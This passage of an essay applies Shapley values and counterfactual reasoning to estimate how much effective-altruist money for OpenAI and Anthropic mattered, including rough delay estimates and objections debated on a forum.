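Suppose a laboratory starts if and only if its founders and at least one of two funders, A and B, take part. Counting the founders as one party, the three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival starts the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Founders, A, B | A |
| Founders, B, A | B |
| A, founders, B | Founders |
| B, founders, A | Founders |
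| A, B, founders | Founders |
| B, A, founders | Founders |

The founders make the difference in four of the six possible orders, so their Shapley value is 2/3, and each funder's is 1/6. But each funder's simple counterfactual is zero, because the other one would have paid.

The simple counterfactual and the Shapley value answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to fund the laboratory, or asking whether history would have changed without funder A, needs the simple counterfactual, which shows that A made no difference. Someone dividing credit or blame for a laboratory that did start can reasonably use the Shapley value, because under the simple counterfactual each of the two funders could truthfully deny making any difference, and neither would receive any credit or blame.

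Sempere gives an example involving harm that is closer to the arguments about OpenAI. Ten people each copy GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built, and release it, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's simple counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but each has a Shapley value of a tenth of the damage. When Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", he was estimating what the grant changed. Critics who ask how much responsibility Good Ventures shares for what OpenAI did are asking a different question.

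Anthropic's Series A resembles the case with two funders. If Eric Schmidt or another investor would have stepped in, the effective altruists' simple counterfactual was about zero, although they still had a positive Shapley value. (This applies only to the broad count.)

The Series B is different, because no other investor was obviously ready to put in $500 million. The outcome here is the proportion of the $580 million that Anthropic raised. If the founders could have raised 20 per cent from the other investors alone, 86 per cent from FTX alone and the full amount from both, FTX's Shapley value is 41 per cent, the founders' is 51 per cent and the other investors' is 8 per cent. Here FTX's Shapley value is smaller than its simple counterfactual, which is 80 per cent.

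OpenAI's donors fall somewhere between. Suppose OpenAI needed its founders and any two of Good Ventures, Hoffman and Newell to survive until 2019. Each donor's simple counterfactual is then zero, each donor's Shapley value is again 1/6, and the founders' joint Shapley value is 1/2. If OpenAI needed all three donors, each donor's simple counterfactual would be the whole of OpenAI's survival, and the founders and each donor would have a Shapley value of 1/4. Nobody knows which case is nearer the truth, but Good Ventures' Shapley value differs only from 17 to 25 per cent between them, while its simple counterfactual goes from zero to 100 per cent.

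### Objections to the Shapley value

The most common objection to dividing credit is that it can lead people to make bad decisions. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of a project worth $1 billion that will fail unless one more person contributes, at a cost of $2. If that person counts only a billionth of the benefit as theirs, they will refuse, because they would be spending $2 to gain $1. Commenters on the post replied that a proper calculation would also subtract what all the other contributors could have done with their time and money, but one of them conceded that Shapley values might fail badly in such a case.

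The objection is strongest when the other contributors have already committed. If Bob has irrevocably paid his $1,000 to the expensive project, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by giving elsewhere, so she should complete it. Defenders of Shapley values answer that Bob is no longer making a choice, so the calculation should treat his money as given. Alice is then the only contributor left, and her Shapley value equals her simple counterfactual. That seems right, but it requires deciding whose choices are still open, which is hard with a group of investors who are watching one another.

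*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later defence on the same forum, uses the example of three teams trying to make a vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed, so the three simple counterfactuals add up to 37.5 per cent, though the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5 per cent. Funders who looked only at the 12.5 per cent might fund none of the teams.

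A commenter found a problem in the other direction, which is that Shapley values can lead too many teams to go ahead. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. One or two teams produce a net gain of 2, but three produce a net gain of only 1. With three teams, each still has a positive Shapley value of 1/3, so all three go ahead. The reply was that funders should compare Shapley values per dollar across all their options, not merely check that they are above zero.

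The most awkward problem in dividing credit for a laboratory's founding is deciding who counts as one contributor. Sempere shows this with a charity that reminds parents to vaccinate their children. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the Indian government counts as a single contributor, and for about 45,000 if ten government bodies are all necessary. Anthropic had seven co-founders. If each was indispensable and either of two funders would have been enough, counting the founders separately rather than as one contributor cuts each funder's Shapley value from 1/6 to 1/72, even though the money is the same. This is because a funder gets credit only when it arrives after all seven founders and before the other funder. The figures of 17 and 41 per cent therefore illustrate the method and should not be treated as findings.

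### Rough estimates for the three payments

Simple counterfactuals have a different weakness, which is that nobody knows what the other funders would have done. One way to deal with this is to give each possibility a probability. In the table below, full replacement means others would have supplied the money in time, late replacement means they would have supplied it after a delay, and no replacement means the laboratory would have had to manage without it.

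All the probabilities are assumptions, chosen to fit the evidence on other investors and donors. The delays are rougher than they look:

- For OpenAI, seven months is how long $30 million lasted at the 2018 rate, and three months is roughly one yearly instalment.
- For the Series A, counted broadly, four months is the gap between Anthropic's round and Cohere's first, and twenty months is the wait until Google's investment became public.
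- For the Series B, three months and eight months are the estimates for a round that came a year late and for no round at all, if Anthropic spent $200 million by February 2023.

| Payment | Full replacement | Late replacement | No replacement | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grant | 40% | 45%, costing 3 months | 15%, costing 7 months | 2.4 months |
| Anthropic Series A | 40% | 50%, costing 4 months | 10%, costing 20 months | 4.0 months |
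| Anthropic Series B | 10% | 70%, costing 3 months | 20%, costing 8 months | 3.7 months |

The average delay is the sum of each possible delay multiplied by its probability. For the OpenAI grant, that is 0.45 × 3 + 0.15 × 7 = 2.4.

Someone else might choose quite different probabilities, so the next table keeps the delays unchanged and applies the same two alternative sets to every payment. In the easy case, the chances of full, late and no replacement are 70, 25 and 5 per cent. In the hard case, they are 10, 50 and 40 per cent.

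| Payment | Easy to replace | Estimate above | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grant | 1.1 months | 2.4 months | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic Series A | 2.0 months | 4.0 months | 10.0 months |
| Anthropic Series B | 1.2 months | 3.7 months | 4.7 months |

The easy case is implausible for the Series B, given how much other new AI companies were raising, but it is a useful test. Doubling or halving every delay does the same to the results.

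For the OpenAI grant and the Series B, the average delay stays under ten months even in the hard case with every delay doubled. It is always above zero because it isn't certain that others would have paid in full and on time. So the cash alone probably brought each laboratory's work forward by weeks or months.

The ranking of the payments is much less certain. If Anthropic spent $300 million by February 2023 instead of $200 million, the Series B delays become eight and twelve months, and the average rises to 8.0 months, twice the Series A figure.

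The Series A estimate is the most fragile, because half of its four months comes from a 10 per cent chance that no one else would have paid. Raising that chance to 20 per cent, and lowering the chance of full replacement to match, adds two months. The same change adds less than one month for either of the other payments. The twenty months assumed if no one else had paid may also be too short, since seven people with good job offers might not have stayed together that long. Evidence that investors turned the founders down in early 2021 would help show that effective-altruist money mattered to Anthropic's existence.

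Removing both payments could have delayed Anthropic by more than the sum of the two separate delays. If the founders had struggled to raise a Series A, they would have had less to show by October 2021, and the next round would have been harder to raise too.

### What the cash figures miss

One investor's commitment can draw in others. Suppose Tallinn bought a third of the Series A, about $41 million. If McClave, Schmidt and the rest would have stayed out without a lead investor, his simple counterfactual was the whole $124 million. If another investor was waiting to buy his shares, it was zero. His share of the funds is a third in both cases. Sempere gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on mosquito nets and so persuades a foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent half as well. The charity's simple counterfactual is $1.2 million, but its Shapley value is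 $1.1 million because the two organizations share the credit for the foundation's switch.

What the foundation would otherwise have done with its money matters in that example, and the same is true of Good Ventures in 2017. Good Ventures could have spent the $30 million on several years of work at groups that only studied AI risk. A full measure of the grant's effect on the world would subtract what those groups might have achieved with the money, and nobody has tried to estimate that.

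The grant's endorsement of OpenAI could easily have mattered as much as its cash. One forum participant guessed that effective altruists working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. If the endorsement accounted for even a tenth of that, it brought advanced AI forward by 0.6 to 3.6 months, about as much as the cash did. The guess is one person's, and the tenth is an assumption.

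Figures for cash or delay hardly reflect the value of a board seat. Open Philanthropy also expected several benefits of funding OpenAI to fall outside the organization. It hoped to understand AI research better, get to know leading researchers, and connect OpenAI with risk-focused groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded. It thought researchers who wanted to work on safety would have better careers as a result.

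Votes are easier to measure than advice. If Helen Toner's seat had been empty, the other three votes would still have been enough to dismiss Altman, so the simple counterfactual impact of her vote was zero. If the four votes for dismissal were interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of a quarter. Neither figure includes the effect of anything she may have said to Sutskever beforehand.

An earlier grant can also affect a later investment. Good Ventures was helping to fund OpenAI while several of Anthropic's future founders built the track record there that they later took to investors. If losing the grant had put OpenAI seven months behind, GPT-3 might not have come out until 2021. The group might then have left later, or with a weaker record, and sought money in 2022 as technology shares fell. But Moskovitz thought a shorter runway would have led OpenAI to set up its for-profit company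 sooner. The quarrel that split the laboratory, and Anthropic's founding, might then have come sooner too. The grant could therefore have either hastened or delayed Anthropic. The Series A estimates leave out this effect because they start from the founders' position in 2021.

### Weight and whether the effect was good

None of these measures shows whether an effect was good. A larger counterfactual weight makes the grant look worse to OpenAI's critics and better to its admirers.

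Weighing the good effects against the bad takes a further judgement. In a forum exchange about the grant, one participant said that making OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment would easily justify making the AI race 0.001 per cent faster, though they thought the real speed-up was much larger. Another answered that a speed-up of 0.1 per cent would probably do more harm than the extra focus did good, but said they were so uncertain that a decent counterargument could change their mind.
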